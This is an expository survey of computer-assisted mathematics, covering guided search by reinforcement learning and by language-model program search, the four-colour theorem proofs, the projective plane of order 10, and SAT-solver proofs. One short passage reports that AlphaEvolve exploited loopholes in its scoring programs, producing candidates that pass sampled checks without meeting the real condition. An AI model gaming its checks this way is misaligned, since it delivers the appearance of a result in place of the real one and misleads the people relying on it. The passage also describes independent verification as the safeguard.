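Simulated annealing changes one candidate at a time and does not use the changes it rejects to guide later ones. Wagner (2021), in *Constructions in combinatorics via neural networks*, used reinforcement learning, in which a program adjusts its behaviour in response to a reward. A graph is a set of points (vertices) with edges between some of them. Wagner turned a graph into a string of choices by listing all pairs of vertices and writing 1 for an edge and 0 for no edge, so a graph on 19 vertices becomes a string of 171 digits.

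The program builds the string from left to right using a neural network, a function with many adjustable numbers. The network takes the choices made so far and the current pair, and outputs a probability. The program writes 1 with that probability and 0 otherwise. It generates a large batch of graphs this way, scores each completed graph, and keeps only the best few per cent. It then adjusts the network to make the choices in those graphs slightly more likely, and generates the next batch. This is called the cross-entropy method. The network is given no information about the problem, so only the scoring function has to change from one conjecture to the next.

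One conjecture was that λ + μ is at least √(n − 1) + 1 for every connected graph with n ≥ 3 vertices. Here μ is the matching number, the largest number of edges that share no vertices. λ is the largest eigenvalue, the number for which one can put positive weights on the vertices so that the weights of each vertex's neighbours add up to λ times its own weight.

Wagner's program found a counterexample with 19 vertices, typically after a few hours on an ordinary PC. The graph consists of two hubs with eight leaves each and a middle vertex joined to both hubs. If each leaf has weight 1, each hub √10 and the middle vertex 2, then the weights of every vertex's neighbours add up to √10 times its own weight. For a hub, that sum is 8 + 2 = 10. So λ = √10, and μ = 2 because every edge touches one of the two hubs. Therefore λ + μ is about 5.16, but the conjecture requires at least 5.24.

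Dragan Stevanović had already refuted the conjecture with a graph of 600 vertices. Wagner wrote that it appeared to hold up to 18 vertices, but *A Systematization of the Wagner Framework* (2024) reports a counterexample with 18. Removing one leaf from Wagner's 19-vertex graph gives such a counterexample, with a sum of 5.10 where the conjecture requires at least 5.12. A guided search can miss an example that is one leaf away from the graph it finds at the next size, so finding nothing at a given size is only weak evidence that no example exists.

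A second conjecture claimed that a certain combination of distances in a graph is always positive. After a few days the program had found only a near miss, a 30-vertex graph with a value of about 0.4, but all its best graphs had the same shape, a long path with a star near the middle. Wagner enlarged that shape by hand and found a counterexample with 203 vertices. A 48-vertex tree similarly led him to prove that a conjecture of Karen Collins fails for infinitely many trees. The program also improved on a guess by Richard Brualdi and Lei Cao about matrices of zeros and ones.

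### Searching among programs

*Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) introduced FunSearch, which searches among programs that build objects. A language model rewrites the programs, and a fixed program runs and scores them. Its best-known result concerns cap sets. A cap set is a collection of strings of n digits, each 0, 1 or 2, in which no three different strings add up to a multiple of 3 in every position. For n = 8 there are 6,561 strings and thus 2⁶⁵⁶¹ possible collections.

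People wrote the frame of the program, which goes through the strings in order of priority and adds each one that keeps the collection a cap set. The language model wrote only the function that assigns the priorities. FunSearch gave it two earlier versions of the function, the better one last, and prompted it for a third. It ran each new version, stored it with its score, and used the better ones in later prompts. To avoid getting stuck in local optima, it kept separate populations of programs, called islands. Every four hours it deleted the programs on the worse half of the islands and restarted each of those islands from the best program of a surviving one.

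FunSearch, in which a language model proposes programs, found a cap set of 512 strings for n = 8, where the previous record was 496. Only four of 140 runs found one that large. The program is short enough to read, and Romera-Paredes and colleagues turned it into an explicit construction. In a related problem, they noticed that a program treated four groups of three positions in the same way, and they decided to search only for objects with that symmetry. This raised the lower bound on the growth rate of cap sets from 2.2180 to 2.2202, still far below the upper bound of 2.756.

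FunSearch used about a million samples from its language model. Its successor, AlphaEvolve (2025), needs only thousands because it uses stronger models and rewrites whole files of code. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues mostly used AlphaEvolve to evolve search programs. Each program has a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve the best object found so far, and is scored on the quality of what it finds. One slow call to a language model can thus start a conventional search through millions of candidates.

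In tests on 67 problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known results in most cases, improved on them in several, and fell short in others. One improvement concerns Kakeya sets, which contain a line in every direction. In a three-dimensional space whose coordinates are the remainders on division by a prime p, AlphaEvolve found a Kakeya set with at most p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8 points for every p that leaves remainder 1 on division by 4. For p = 5, that is 53 of the 125 points. The two main terms were already known, so the gain is small, but the construction works for infinitely many primes. Google DeepMind's Deep Think wrote a proof, and its AlphaProof translated it into Lean. AlphaProof could not formalize the four-dimensional proof, so people checked it by hand.

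Expert hints made a large difference. On a related problem in the plane, AlphaEvolve stalled until Georgiev and colleagues gave it the size of set that was possible, after which it found sets of that size. They conclude that it does best when a construction is within reach of current mathematics but nobody has spent the time to find the right combination of standard ideas.

### Ramsey numbers in 2026

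Nagda, Raghavan and Thakurta (2026), in *Reinforced Generation of Combinatorial Structures*, used AlphaEvolve to improve nine lower bounds for Ramsey numbers. The number R(r,s) is the smallest group size that guarantees r mutual acquaintances or s mutual strangers. Programs earned points for the size of a valid graph, one that contains neither, with a large bonus for beating the record. They could also earn up to half a point for a slightly larger graph with few violations. The programs AlphaEvolve evolved were variants of random local search, many starting from symmetric graphs, and a program that worked for one pair (r,s) did not seem to work for others. For R(3,3) and R(3,4), AlphaEvolve copied the known graphs from the language model's memory.

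One of the nine bounds, for R(4,20), rose from 234 to 237. Five months later, *Ramsey number R(4,20) ≥ 252* (Yu, 2026) raised it by another 15 with simulated annealing. Choosing where to search mattered more here than improving the search method. Yu placed 251 points on a circle and again let the colour of an edge depend only on its length. That leaves 125 lengths to colour, or about 4 × 10³⁷ possible colourings. Yu sorted the lengths into five classes using the remainders that fifth powers leave on division by 251, and allowed red lengths from only two classes at a time. Annealing within such a pool of 50 lengths found 32 red lengths that work.

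In *Lower bounds for Ramsey numbers*, Cremer (2026) had OpenAI's coding agent Codex write and run the search, and suggested ideas along the way. To raise the bound for R(6,8) from 134 to 135, the search started from a 133-point colouring that Exoo and Milos Tatarevic had published. It added a copy of one point, which created 281 bad groups, and repaired the colouring until only seven were left. When it could not get below seven, it switched to a finer measure, the number of new bad groups that breaking the easiest remaining one would create. A run of 43 switches still left seven bad groups but cut this number from 17 to 8, and later runs removed all the bad groups. In the search for R(8,10), deliberately disrupting four edges raised the number of bad groups from 1 to 140, and repair then brought it to zero.

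Nagda and colleagues had written that it was unclear whether simply asking a language model would produce objects of this kind. Cremer reports that by October GPT-6 Pro had done so, finding three colourings that improved the R(8,10) bound from 343 to 344, each in a separate session that began with a one-sentence request.

### Formulas and conjectures

Guided search can also find a formula. An integer-relation algorithm takes several numbers to many decimal places and looks for whole numbers, not all zero, by which to multiply them so that the results add up to zero. Like the search for the Mertens counterexample, it can work by finding short vectors in a lattice. In 1995, David Bailey, Peter Borwein and Simon Plouffe used the PSLQ algorithm, by Helaman Ferguson and Bailey, to look for a formula for π. They wanted one that would give a distant binary digit of π without the digits before it,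 as a known series does for the logarithm of 2. Write Sⱼ for the sum of 1/(16ᵏ(8k + j)) over k = 0, 1, 2, …. The search found

π = 4S₁ − 2S₄ − S₅ − S₆.

The k = 0 terms give 4 − 1/2 − 1/5 − 1/6 = 3.1333…, and adding the k = 1 terms gives 3.1414….

High precision is essential. With π and eight sums, and integer multipliers from −10 to 10, there are about 8 × 10¹¹ combinations, so some will equal zero to around ten decimal places by chance. Agreement to a hundred places leaves no reasonable doubt that a relation is real, but it is not a proof.

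The proof is short. Since 1/(8k + j) is the area under y^(8k+j−1) between 0 and 1, the right-hand side equals the area under

16(4 − 2y³ − y⁴ − y⁵)/(16 − y⁸).

The factor (y² + 2)(y² + 2y + 2) cancels, which leaves 16(1 − y)/((2 − y²)(y² − 2y + 2)). First-year calculus shows that the area under this curve from 0 to 1 is π. Checking the formula takes a page, but few people would have thought of it.

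Data can suggest a conjecture that nobody can yet prove. Around 1960, Bryan Birch and Peter Swinnerton-Dyer used EDSAC 2, a computer at Cambridge, to study elliptic curves such as y² = x³ − 2. The solution x = 3, y = 5 of this equation leads to infinitely many other solutions in fractions. The rank of a curve is the number of independent solutions needed to generate all the others, apart from a finite set.

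Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer counted solutions in remainders modulo a prime p instead of in fractions. For p = 7, the curve has six solutions, with x = 3, 5 or 6 and y = 2 or 5. By convention, one more "at infinity" is counted, so the total is N₇ = 7. They multiplied the ratios Nₚ/p for all primes p up to a limit X, and the product seemed to grow like a power of log X, with the rank as the exponent. A later form of this observation, the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture, is a Millennium Prize problem and is still open. *Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI* compares such computer data to the prime tables that Gauss and others calculated by hand, which led to the prime number theorem.

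Siemion Fajtlowicz's program Graffiti, from the 1980s, proposed conjectures itself. It stored a collection of graphs with many numerical properties of each, generated inequalities between the properties, and dropped any that failed for a stored graph. Because most true inequalities are dull, it also discarded those that followed from others or added nothing to them. When someone refuted a conjecture, Fajtlowicz could add the counterexample to the collection so that the program would not propose that conjecture again.

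One of Graffiti's conjectures was that the average distance between two vertices of a connected graph never exceeds the size of the largest set of vertices with no edges between them. Fan Chung proved it in 1988. The conjecture about λ + μ that Wagner refuted also came from a program, AutoGraphiX. Another program found the small counterexample, but people chose the properties used by the first program and the score used by the second.

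### Representations and scores

All these searches need a way of writing candidates down, called a representation, and a score that a program can compute. A narrow representation makes the search faster but can exclude the answer. Colouring edges by length worked for Yu, but a search for R(5,5) limited to such colourings of 42 points would have missed all 656 known examples, because none of them has that much symmetry. Graffiti could only produce inequalities between properties that Fajtlowicz had programmed.

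The score has to be quick to compute. Wagner's method did well on matrices up to about 10 × 10, but for larger ones the score, a quantity called the permanent, took too long to compute. The score should also change gradually. Georgiev and colleagues worked on a problem about arranging cylinders so that every two touch. A score based on the distances between cylinders worked better than a count of touching pairs, because it improves as a pair gets closer. Romera-Paredes and colleagues make the same point about proofs, where it is hard to measure how close a failed attempt is to being correct.

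A search can also score well without finding what was wanted. Georgiev and colleagues saw AlphaEvolve exploit loopholes in its scoring programs. For example, if a function must be positive everywhere but the scoring program tests it only at sample points, a search can find one that dips below zero between them. Such a mistake only wastes time if an exact check follows, but if the scoring program is the only check, the false example is accepted. Cremer's colourings had to pass two independently written programs that looked for every bad group, so a fault in the search could not have caused a bad colouring to be accepted.

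## Proving a theorem by checking every case

A proof by exhaustion can show that no object of some kind exists, which guided search cannot do. When the theorem concerns infinitely many objects, people first have to prove that checking a finite list of cases is enough. The four-colour theorem, the standard example, covers infinitely many maps, and its proofs reduce them to a list of small patterns that a computer can test one at a time.

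### The smallest map that needs five colours

Put a dot in each country of a map and join two dots if their countries share a border. The result is a graph drawn without crossings, and the task is to colour its vertices so that neighbours have different colours. Adding edges only makes this harder, so it is enough to consider triangulations, in which every region is a triangle.

Suppose the theorem is false. Then some triangulations need five colours, and one with the fewest vertices is called a minimal counterexample. Four colours suffice for every smaller triangulation. The proof shows that no minimal counterexample can exist.

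A minimal counterexample to the four colour theorem must have a vertex with at most five neighbours. Suppose a triangulation has V vertices, E edges and F regions. Euler's formula gives V − E + F = 2. Each region has three edges and each edge borders two regions, so 3F = 2E, and substituting this into Euler's formula gives E = 3V − 6. The degree of a vertex is its number of neighbours. Each edge adds 1 to the degrees of two vertices, so the degrees add up to 2E = 6V − 12. The average degree is therefore below 6, so some vertex has degree 3, 4 or 5.

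Alfred Kempe, a London barrister, tried in 1879 to rule out each of these degrees:

- Degree 3: remove the vertex and colour the rest with four colours, which is possible because the rest is smaller. The three neighbours use at most three colours, so one is left for the vertex.
- Degree 4: remove the vertex again. The only difficult case is when the neighbours have colours 1, 2, 3 and 4, in that order. Start at the neighbour with colour 1 and follow every path that uses only colours 1 and 3. If these paths never reach the neighbour with colour 3, swap 1 and 3 along them, which frees colour 1. If they do reach it, they form a fence, closed by the missing vertex, between the other two neighbours. No path of colours 2 and 4 can cross it, so swapping 2 and 4 on one side frees colour 2.
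- Degree 5: let the neighbours have colours 1, 2, 1, 3, 4 in order. If no single swap frees a colour, there are two fences, one of colours 2 and 3 and one of colours 2 and 4. Kempe used them to make two swaps, one for each neighbour with colour 1, and so freed colour 1.

Each swap in the last case works by itself. But the two fences can cross at a vertex with colour 2, and then one swap can open a gap in the other fence by turning a 4 into a 1. Percy Heawood pointed out this flaw in 1890, after mathematicians had accepted the proof for 11 years.

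### Reducible configurations

Later work on the theorem kept Kempe's strategy despite his mistake. A configuration is a small patch of a triangulation with the degree of each vertex specified. A set of configurations is unavoidable if every triangulation contains at least one of them, and a configuration is reducible if no minimal counterexample can contain it. An unavoidable set of reducible configurations therefore proves the theorem. Kempe had an unavoidable set, consisting of single vertices of degree 3, 4 and 5, but could not show that the degree-5 vertex was reducible.

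The basic test for reducibility is mechanical. The vertices just outside a configuration form a ring around it. If the configuration is removed from a minimal counterexample, the rest of the graph, including the ring, can be coloured.

1. List all colourings of the ring, treating two as the same if they differ only in the names of the colours.
2. Mark those that extend across the configuration.
3. Mark any other colouring that swaps outside the ring can always turn into a marked one. The rest of the map is unknown, but its fences cannot cross fences of the two other colours, so they can link the ring vertices in only finitely many ways.
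4. Repeat step 3 until it produces no new marks. If every colouring has a mark, the configuration is reducible.

For a vertex of degree 4 the list has four entries, 1212, 1213, 1232 and 1234. The first three leave a colour free, and Kempe's swap frees one for 1234. For a vertex of degree 5 the list has ten entries. Five leave a colour free, but the other five never get a mark, because in some maps every swap turns one of them into another. The test therefore needs larger patches, and the lists grow quickly. A ring of 14 vertices has 199,291 colourings. Appel and Haken's rule of thumb is that each extra ring vertex triples the number of colourings and quadruples the computer time.

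A configuration that fails this test may still be reducible by a stronger method, which George Birkhoff developed in 1913. This method replaces the patch with a smaller one and colours the resulting map.

### Discharging

Heinrich Heesch introduced a method for showing that a set is unavoidable, which resembles the movement of electric charge. Each vertex of degree d starts with charge 6 − d, so by the count above, the charges of a triangulation add up to 12. Kempe had already dealt with vertices of degree less than 5, so only vertices of degree 5 start with positive charge. Charge then moves between nearby vertices by a fixed rule. The total remains 12, so some vertex must end up with positive charge, and its neighbourhood must be of a kind that allows this under the rule.

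Appel and Haken give a small example. Each vertex of degree 5 sends 1/5 to every neighbour of degree 7 or more. There are four kinds of vertex to consider:

- A vertex of degree 5 sends away its whole charge unless it has a neighbour of degree 5 or 6.
- A vertex of degree 6 starts at 0 and receives nothing.
- A vertex of degree 7 starts at −1 and becomes positive only if at least six of its seven neighbours have degree 5. Two of those six must then be adjacent.
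- A vertex of degree 8 starts at −2 and receives at most 8/5, so it stays negative. Larger degrees do worse.

Every triangulation without vertices of degree below 5 contains a vertex of degree 5 next to one of degree 5 or 6. This covers infinitely many graphs, but the proof has only four cases. Neither pattern is reducible, so this rule does not prove the four-colour theorem. A proof needs a rule whose surviving neighbourhoods all contain reducible configurations.

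### The proofs of 1976 and 1997

Nobody knew beforehand whether finding such a rule was feasible. Heesch had estimated in 1950 that the set would need about 10,000 configurations. A program by his student Karl Dürre took 26 hours on one difficult configuration with a ring of 14, and specialists expected rings of up to 18. Appel and Haken estimated that a thousand configurations with rings of 18 would take a very large computer more than 11 years.

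They therefore began in 1972 by asking whether the approach was feasible. Heesch had noticed that known reducible configurations lacked certain features, such as, in most circumstances, a vertex adjacent to four vertices of the ring. These features are easy to check for, so Appel and Haken could estimate the size of a suitable set without running the slow test. They wrote a program to carry out the discharging, studied the output, changed the rules and ran it again. By 1975 the program was combining their tricks into strategies they described as "often much cleverer than those we would have tried". This is hard to reconcile with Liu's view that no ideas in twentieth-century computer proofs came from the machine.

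Appel and Haken abandoned their discharging program when it became too rigid to modify, and did the final discharging by hand. Whenever a neighbourhood contained no configuration that the computer could reduce, they changed the rules to move the charge elsewhere, about 500 times in all. They finished in June 1976 with John Koch, a graduate student who wrote reducibility programs. No configuration had a ring of more than 14 vertices. Appel and Haken put the final number of configurations at 1,482, down from the 1,834 that other accounts give.

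Richard Lipton recalls in *The Four Color Theorem* (2009) that Haken could almost always tell at a glance whether a small graph was reducible. Haken also said that if one configuration turned out to be irreducible, it would be easy to find a substitute. That made the proof sturdier than one that needs every configuration on its list, though his claim rests on experience, not a theorem.

The paper's referees checked the discharging from the full notes and the reducibility with their own program, but doubts remained. In *The Four-Colour Theorem*, Robertson, Sanders and colleagues (1997) worried less about the computer than about the part for human readers, which was long and tedious and, as far as they knew, had never been independently checked in full. They tried to read it, soon gave up, and spent a year making their own proof.

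Their set has 633 configurations, and 32 discharging rules replace the 300 or more of the 1976 proof. They multiplied all charges by 10 to avoid fractions, so the total is 120. Vertices can have any degree, so the proof needs an argument that disposes of all the large ones together. By hand, Robertson and colleagues showed that if no listed configuration is present, a vertex receives at most 5 units from each neighbour. A vertex of degree d starts with 10(6 − d) and receives at most 5d, so it ends with at most

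10(6 − d) + 5d = 60 − 5d,

which is zero or less whenever d is at least 12. They also handled degrees 5 and 6 by hand. That left only degrees 7 to 11, for which they wrote proofs of about 13,000 lines in a form that a computer can check.

In *The Four Color Theorem with Linearly Many Reducible Configurations* (2026), Inoue, Kawarabayashi and colleagues prove a stronger result than the four colour theorem. They show that the number of separate places where a triangulation can be reduced grows in proportion to its size. This gives a much faster way to colour maps, but the proof needs a longer list of reducible configurations.

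| Proof | Configurations | What people did | What computers did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appel and Haken, 1976 | 1,482 | They designed the discharging and analysed about 10,000 neighbourhoods by hand. | They tested reducibility, in 1,200 hours on three machines. |
| Robertson and colleagues, 1997 | 633 | They chose the rules and proved unavoidability for degrees 5, 6 and 12 upwards. | They tested reducibility in 3 hours and checked degrees 7 to 11 in 20 minutes. |
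| Inoue and colleagues, 2026 | more than 8,200 | They proved that neighbourhoods of limited size and degree are enough. | They tested reducibility and covered more than 2¹⁰⁰ neighbourhoods in groups, in a couple of hours on 256 cores. |

In all three proofs, people supplied the reduction, the argument that checking the listed cases is enough. Computers tested the cases and, over time, did more of the work of showing that the list is unavoidable. Inoue and colleagues remark that nobody needs to look at their configurations, since only the programs read the file containing them.

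### A plane with 111 points

In the four-colour theorem the difficulty was that there are infinitely many maps. The projective plane of order 10 is a finite problem from the outset, and the difficulty is its size. A projective plane of order n consists of n² + n + 1 points and as many lines. Each line contains n + 1 points, any two lines share exactly one point, and any two points lie on exactly one line. The plane of order 2 has seven points and these seven lines:

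124, 235, 346, 457, 561, 672, 713.

Projective planes of order n exist whenever n is a power of a prime, such as 2, 3, 4, 5, 7, 8 or 9. Gaston Tarry's work of 1900 rules out order 6. Richard Bruck and Herbert Ryser proved in 1949 that if the order of a plane leaves remainder 1 or 2 when divided by 4, it must be a sum of two squares, which also rules out 6. Their theorem does not rule out order 10, since 10 = 1 + 9, and no other theoretical result settled that case.

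A projective plane of order 10 would have 111 points and 111 lines. It can be written as a table with a row for each line and a column for each point, with a 1 where the line contains the point and a 0 elsewhere. The table has 12,321 entries, so a computer can't try every way of filling it in.

Coding theory, the study of strings of digits that allow errors to be corrected, made the problem manageable. Adding rows of the table position by position, with 1 + 1 = 0, produces strings called codewords. The weight of a codeword is the number of 1s in it. A single row has weight 11, and the sum of two rows has weight 20 because their lines share one point, where the 1s cancel.

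In 1970, Edward Assmus and Harold Mattson noted that the numbers of codewords of weight 12, 15 and 16 determine the number of codewords of every other weight. Computer searches between 1973 and 1986 showed that a plane of order 10 could have no codewords of those three weights. Such a plane would therefore have exactly 24,675 codewords of weight 19, so if it can't have any, it doesn't exist.

For every such codeword, 6 "heavy" lines contain 5 of its 19 points each, 37 lines contain 3, and 68 contain 1. These counts are consistent because the heavy lines account for 6 × 10 = 60 pairs of points and the 3-point lines for 37 × 3 = 111, which together make 171, the number of pairs among 19 points.

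Lam, Thiel and Swiercz (1989), in *The Non-Existence of Finite Projective Planes of Order 10*, searched for a plane that contains this pattern:

1. They listed the ways in which the six heavy lines can meet the 19 points. There are 66, apart from rearrangements of rows and columns. Theoretical arguments eliminated 21 and left 45.
2. For each of the 45 they found every way to place the 37 lines with 3 points. Without duplicates, this gave 639,624 partial tables of 43 rows and 19 columns.
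3. They filled in the 68 remaining rows of those columns, which is possible in only one way, and then tried to add the other columns in blocks, one block for each heavy line.

No table reached a fifth block. The 37 easier cases took the equivalent of 800 days on a VAX-11/780, a common computer of the time, and the other eight took about 2,000 hours on a CRAY-1A supercomputer.

### How sure were they?

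Clement Lam and colleagues called the result experimental and discussed how it might be wrong. The CRAY-1A reportedly made about one undetected error per thousand hours, typically by changing a digit in memory, which could make the program skip part of the search without leaving any sign. In *Is This Really the End?*, Lam expected two or three such errors in the run. The team had found one by chance when they reran the last 1,000 partial tables after a hardware failure and the counts for one of them had changed.

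They argued that such errors were very unlikely to matter. A plane of order 10 would contain 24,675 codewords of weight 19, and the search could find the plane from any of them. In the worst case, all of these codewords would lead to the same partial table, and a random error would have to affect that one table out of more than half a million. The chance of this is about one in half a million for a single error, or perhaps one in 200,000 for three errors. If the codewords led to several different tables, the chance would be far smaller.

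This estimate covers only random faults, not programming errors, which can spoil every table of a certain kind. Lam and colleagues guarded against such errors by generating the 66 starting cases with two programs, checking them by hand, and running a slower, simpler program on selected partial tables. They found no sign of a mistake but still asked for someone else to verify the result.

Bright, Cheung and colleagues (2020), in *A SAT-based Resolution of Lam's Problem*, translated the search into logic and gave it to SAT solvers, which also found no plane. The search produced about 110 tebibytes of certificates that a separate program can check, so a reader need not trust the solvers. The result still depends on the scripts that generate the formulas and on older theorems about the code for which no formal proof exists.

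Bright and colleagues agreed with the 1989 search on the 66 starting cases, but their counts of partial tables match in only 37 of the 45 remaining cases. For starting case 39, Lam and colleagues had 1,010 partial tables and Bright and colleagues have 505, exactly half, which may mean that the older program missed a symmetry and counted everything twice. Surplus tables like these only waste time. Case 16 is more worrying, because the older search had 5,958 tables and the new one has 8,040. If the older search missed those 2,082 tables, it could also have missed a plane.

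Most of this disagreement is not visible in the totals, 639,624 and 639,075, which differ by only 549 because the shortfall in case 16 offsets most of the surplus in the other seven. The absolute differences add up to more than 4,700 tables. Lam and colleagues reached the right conclusion, but part of their computation was wrong. They wrote in 1989 that they had kept a careful log of all the searches to help anyone who wanted to check them, but the code and data no longer exist, so nobody can trace the cause.

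### How to carry out such a proof

Anyone who wants to prove a theorem by exhaustion has to take four steps, and each of them can fail in its own way.

1. Prove that the list is complete. This takes a mathematical argument, such as the bound 60 − 5d for vertices of large degree. A computer can help to find the list. Inoue and colleagues ran their program many times, and each time it reported neighbourhoods that contained no configuration from the list. They added configurations until it reported none.

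2. Remove symmetric duplicates. Two tables that differ only in the order of their rows and columns are the same case, and a search that treats them separately may never finish. The danger is that a faulty comparison discards a case that has no equivalent left on the list. Counting offers a check. A ring of four vertices has 84 colourings with four colours, and there are 24 ways to rename the colours. The types 1213, 1232 and 1234 each account for 24 colourings, while 1212 accounts for only 12, because exchanging the two unused colours changes nothing. The sum is 24 + 24 + 24 + 12 = 84, so no type is missing. Lam and colleagues used the same principle to predict how often their program should meet each partial table. Bright and colleagues also stored, for each case they discarded, the rearrangement that turns it into one they kept, so anyone can confirm that it was a duplicate. As a second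 check they undid the removal. Their 650,370 partial tables, which include some that theory rules out later, expand to 56,157,420, and a solver confirmed that there are no others. That took about 150 times as long as the search with duplicates removed.

3. Run the cases and keep a record of each. The record must refer to what the computer actually read. Robertson and colleagues print drawings of their 633 configurations, but their programs read a file, and the two might not match. They therefore suggest treating the file as the official list and the drawings as illustrations.

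4. Repeat the work with independent code. Gašper Fijavž, a student of one of the referees, rewrote both programs of the 1997 proof in another programming language, ran them on two kinds of processor and found no discrepancy. Georges Gonthier's formal proof later removed the need to trust either set of programs.

The fourth step is worth much less if people compare only the final answers. A search that finds no projective plane gives the same output whether it is correct or broken. In 2011, David Roy completed an independent search and confirmed that there is no plane of order 10. His total number of partial tables matches neither the 1989 count nor the newer one, so at least two of the three programs made a mistake, even though all three reached the same answer.

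Bjorn Poonen, in the panel report by Davenport and colleagues, asked what a referee should do when a computation takes too much computing to run more than once. Some of these computations become practical to repeat with time. Bright and colleagues needed about 15,000 processor-hours for the main part of their search, which 30 machines with 32 cores each finished in about 16 hours. Checking the certificates took about 33,000 processor-hours, more than twice as long as finding them.

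## Turning a problem into logic for a SAT solver

For the four-colour theorem and the projective plane of order 10, people wrote search programs that were each useful for only one problem. A SAT solver instead accepts any problem that someone can translate into a fixed, very simple format, so the same program can work on sums, tilings or points in the plane.

SAT is short for satisfiability. The format consists of variables, each of which is true or false, and clauses. A clause is a list of conditions joined by "or", and each condition requires a particular variable to be true or to be false. The solver looks for values that satisfy all the clauses. If it finds them, they are a witness that anyone can check. If none exist, it can write a proof certificate showing this.

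### Five numbers in two classes

Suppose you want to split the numbers from 1 to n into two classes, A and B, so that neither class contains two numbers together with their sum. The two numbers may be equal, so 1 and 2 must go into different classes, since 1 + 1 = 2. For n = 4, you can put 1 and 4 in A and 2 and 3 in B, but for n = 5 no split works.

Six sums are possible with the numbers from 1 to 5. Write x₁ for "1 is in A", x₂ for "2 is in A" and so on, and ¬x₁ for "1 is in B". Each sum gives two clauses:

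| Sum | Not all in A | Not all in B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 + 1 = 2 | ¬x₁ or ¬x₂ | x₁ or x₂ |
| 1 + 2 = 3 | ¬x₁ or ¬x₂ or ¬x₃ | x₁ or x₂ or x₃ |
| 1 + 3 = 4 | ¬x₁ or ¬x₃ or ¬x₄ | x₁ or x₃ or x₄ |
| 1 + 4 = 5 | ¬x₁ or ¬x₄ or ¬x₅ | x₁ or x₄ or x₅ |
| 2 + 2 = 4 | ¬x₂ or ¬x₄ | x₂ or x₄ |
| 2 + 3 = 5 | ¬x₂ or ¬x₃ or ¬x₅ | x₂ or x₃ or x₅ |

The classes are interchangeable, so it is enough to look for a solution with 1 in A. The clauses then leave no choice:

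1. Since 1 + 1 = 2, the number 2 must go into B.
2. Since 2 + 2 = 4, the number 4 must go into A.
3. Since 1 + 3 = 4, and both 1 and 4 are in A, the number 3 must go into B.
4. Since 1 + 4 = 5, the number 5 must go into B.
5. Now 2, 3 and 5 are all in B, and 2 + 3 = 5.

Each step uses a clause in which every condition but one has failed, so the remaining one must hold. Computer scientists call the repeated use of this rule unit propagation. The sum 1 + 2 = 3 was not needed, because 1 and 2 can never be in the same class.

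### How a solver learns from a conflict

In a formula with thousands of variables, the solver soon runs out of forced values and has to guess a value for some variable. A guess may be bad. Suppose that in the small problem the solver first tries 3 in A and then 5 in A. Since 2 + 3 = 5, the number 2 must go into B. That forces both 1 and 4 into A, which already contains 3, and this is a conflict because 1 + 3 = 4.

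A simple program would go back and try 5 in B, but a modern solver first traces the causes of the conflict. The numbers 1 and 4 are in A only because 2 is in B, so putting 2 in B and 3 in A causes a conflict wherever 5 goes. The solver adds this as a new clause, "x₂ or ¬x₃", which rules out 8 of the 32 possible splits. Then it withdraws the trial value for 5 and continues.

With 3 still in A, the new clause puts 2 in A. That forces 1, 4 and 5 into B, where 1 + 4 = 5 is a conflict. The only trial value involved is 3 in A, so the solver adds the clause ¬x₃. Next it might try 1 in A, which fails as before, and add ¬x₁. With 1 in B, 2 must go into A and 4 into B. Then 1, 3 and 4 are all in B, where 1 + 3 = 4 is a conflict. The solver has no trial value left to withdraw, so the problem has no solution.

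The learned clauses, in order, make up the certificate:

1. x₂ or ¬x₃
2. ¬x₃
3. ¬x₁
4. the empty clause, which has no conditions and so cannot be true

To check a line, a program assumes the clause is false, applies unit propagation and confirms that some earlier clause becomes false. It never has to try values, so it can be much simpler than the solver. The first two lines here are unnecessary, because lines 3 and 4 pass the check without them. Real certificates contain many such lines, which checking programs can remove.

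A certificate needs a looser rule to include the assumption that 1 is in A. This assumption does not follow from the clauses, since 1 is in B in one of the two solutions for n = 4. But if the clauses have a solution, they still have one after it is added. The usual certificate format, DRAT, allows clauses that pass a quick test guaranteeing this, so a certificate can include arguments from symmetry.

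### Pythagorean triples, step by step

A Pythagorean triple is three positive whole numbers with a² + b² = c², such as 3, 4 and 5. Ronald Graham offered $100 to anyone who could determine whether all the positive whole numbers can be split into two classes with no such triple in either. Heule, Kullmann and Marek (2016), in *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer*, proved that they cannot. The numbers from 1 to 7,824 can be split this way, but adding 7,825 makes it impossible. There are more than 10²³⁵⁵ ways to split 7,825 numbers, too many to check one by one.

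1. Encode the problem. As in the small example, there is a variable for each number and two clauses for each triple, which makes 18,944 clauses. The program that writes them has 19 lines, few enough for a person to check.

2. Simplify the formula and remove symmetries. If a number belongs to only one triple, it can always go into whichever class avoids trouble after all the others have their places. The clauses for that triple are therefore unnecessary. Dropping them may leave another number with only one triple, so the program repeats the step until nothing changes, which leaves 14,672 clauses. Then it fixes the class of 2,520, the number that occurs most often, because the two classes are interchangeable.

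3. Split the problem into cases. A program gives a variable each of its two values in turn, applies unit propagation and measures how much simpler the formula becomes. It splits on the variable for which both values help most. This produced a million cases, each with between 12 and 49 assumptions. The measure matters enormously. With the standard one, Heule and colleagues expected to need about 300,000 processor-hours, and after tuning it they needed 35,000.

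4. Solve the cases. The program split each case again, into billions of small ones altogether, and passed them to a solver that learns from conflicts. Clauses learned in one small case often help in the next. On 800 processor cores the whole computation took about two days.

5. Check the certificates. There has to be a certificate that the simplification was legitimate, one that each case has no solution, and one that the million cases cover every possibility. For the last of these, a solver shows that no values can escape all the cases at once.

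The certificates came to almost 200 terabytes, too much to share, so Heule and colleagues published a 68-gigabyte list of the cases instead. Anyone with about 13,000 processor-hours available can regenerate the certificates from it. *Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* (2016) reports a second check of all the cases, using a program whose correctness has a machine-checked proof. That check took 2,608 processor-days and did not verify that the clauses were a correct translation of the problem.

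Splitting also helps when there is only one processor. In *Schur Number Five* (2017), a later paper on sums, Heule timed a single hard case with different numbers of sub-cases. As the number grew, the total time rose, then fell well below the time without splitting, reaching its minimum at around 10,000 sub-cases, and then rose again. The measure used for splitting is good at choosing variables that affect the whole formula, while conflict learning is good at finishing a case that has a short refutation.

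### Four more problems

The other results that made the method known differ mainly in how hard the translation was.

| Problem | Result | Processor time to solve | Certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős discrepancy, bound 2 (2014) | A sequence of 1,160 terms exists, but none of 1,161. | about 6 hours | 13 gigabytes, later 850 megabytes |
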